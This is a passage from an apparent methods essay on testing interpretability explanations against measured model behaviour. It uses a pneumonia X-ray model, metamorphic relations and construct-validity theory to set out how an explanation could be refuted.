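An interpretability method would fail most clearly if it missed the tag in the copy that responds to it, or reported the tag in the copy that does not. The researchers have measured both copies' responses directly, so they cannot attribute the error to a model's failure to learn the intended feature.

If the edits look natural and swapping clear X-rays has little effect, an interaction near zero in the four edited versions would refute the prediction about the patch and the fever. A negative interaction would also refute it, because it would mean the model treats the two findings as partly redundant. If the textbook rule predicts the effects of the edits as well as the method does, the method may be right on average but adds nothing about individual patients.

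If the method gives a different explanation at another hospital, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may really behave differently there. The difference counts against the method only if the edits have the same effects at both hospitals. The researchers should set these rules in advance too. Otherwise they could dismiss each failure as a bad edit or an unusual hospital, and no result would count against the method.

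### The objection that nobody knows the truth

Real data cannot confirm a complete explanation of a model, because nobody has the correct one to compare it with, but most of the tests in the protocol don't need a complete explanation. The researchers do not know everything the model does with an X-ray, but they can measure whether adding a tag changes its output. Similarly, Khanbayov and colleagues could say how relabelling the ruler should change the reported speed without knowing the droplet's true speed. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation and use it when they cannot check a program's output directly.

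Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem, since nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 approach, in which researchers start with a theory of how the hidden quantity should relate to things they can measure, then test whether those relations hold. For example, an interaction score should be near zero for a model that adds two separate risk scores, and it should predict the effect of changing both the scan and the note.

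Passing such tests does not prove an explanation correct. Joshi and colleagues point out that evidence usually leaves a group of explanations that the tests cannot distinguish. In the pneumonia example, the model might respond to the word "fever" itself, or to the longer notes that doctors write about feverish patients. If the researchers delete a whole sentence about fever, the model's output should change under either explanation. Replacing "fever" with "no fever" would help to distinguish them because it barely changes the note's length.
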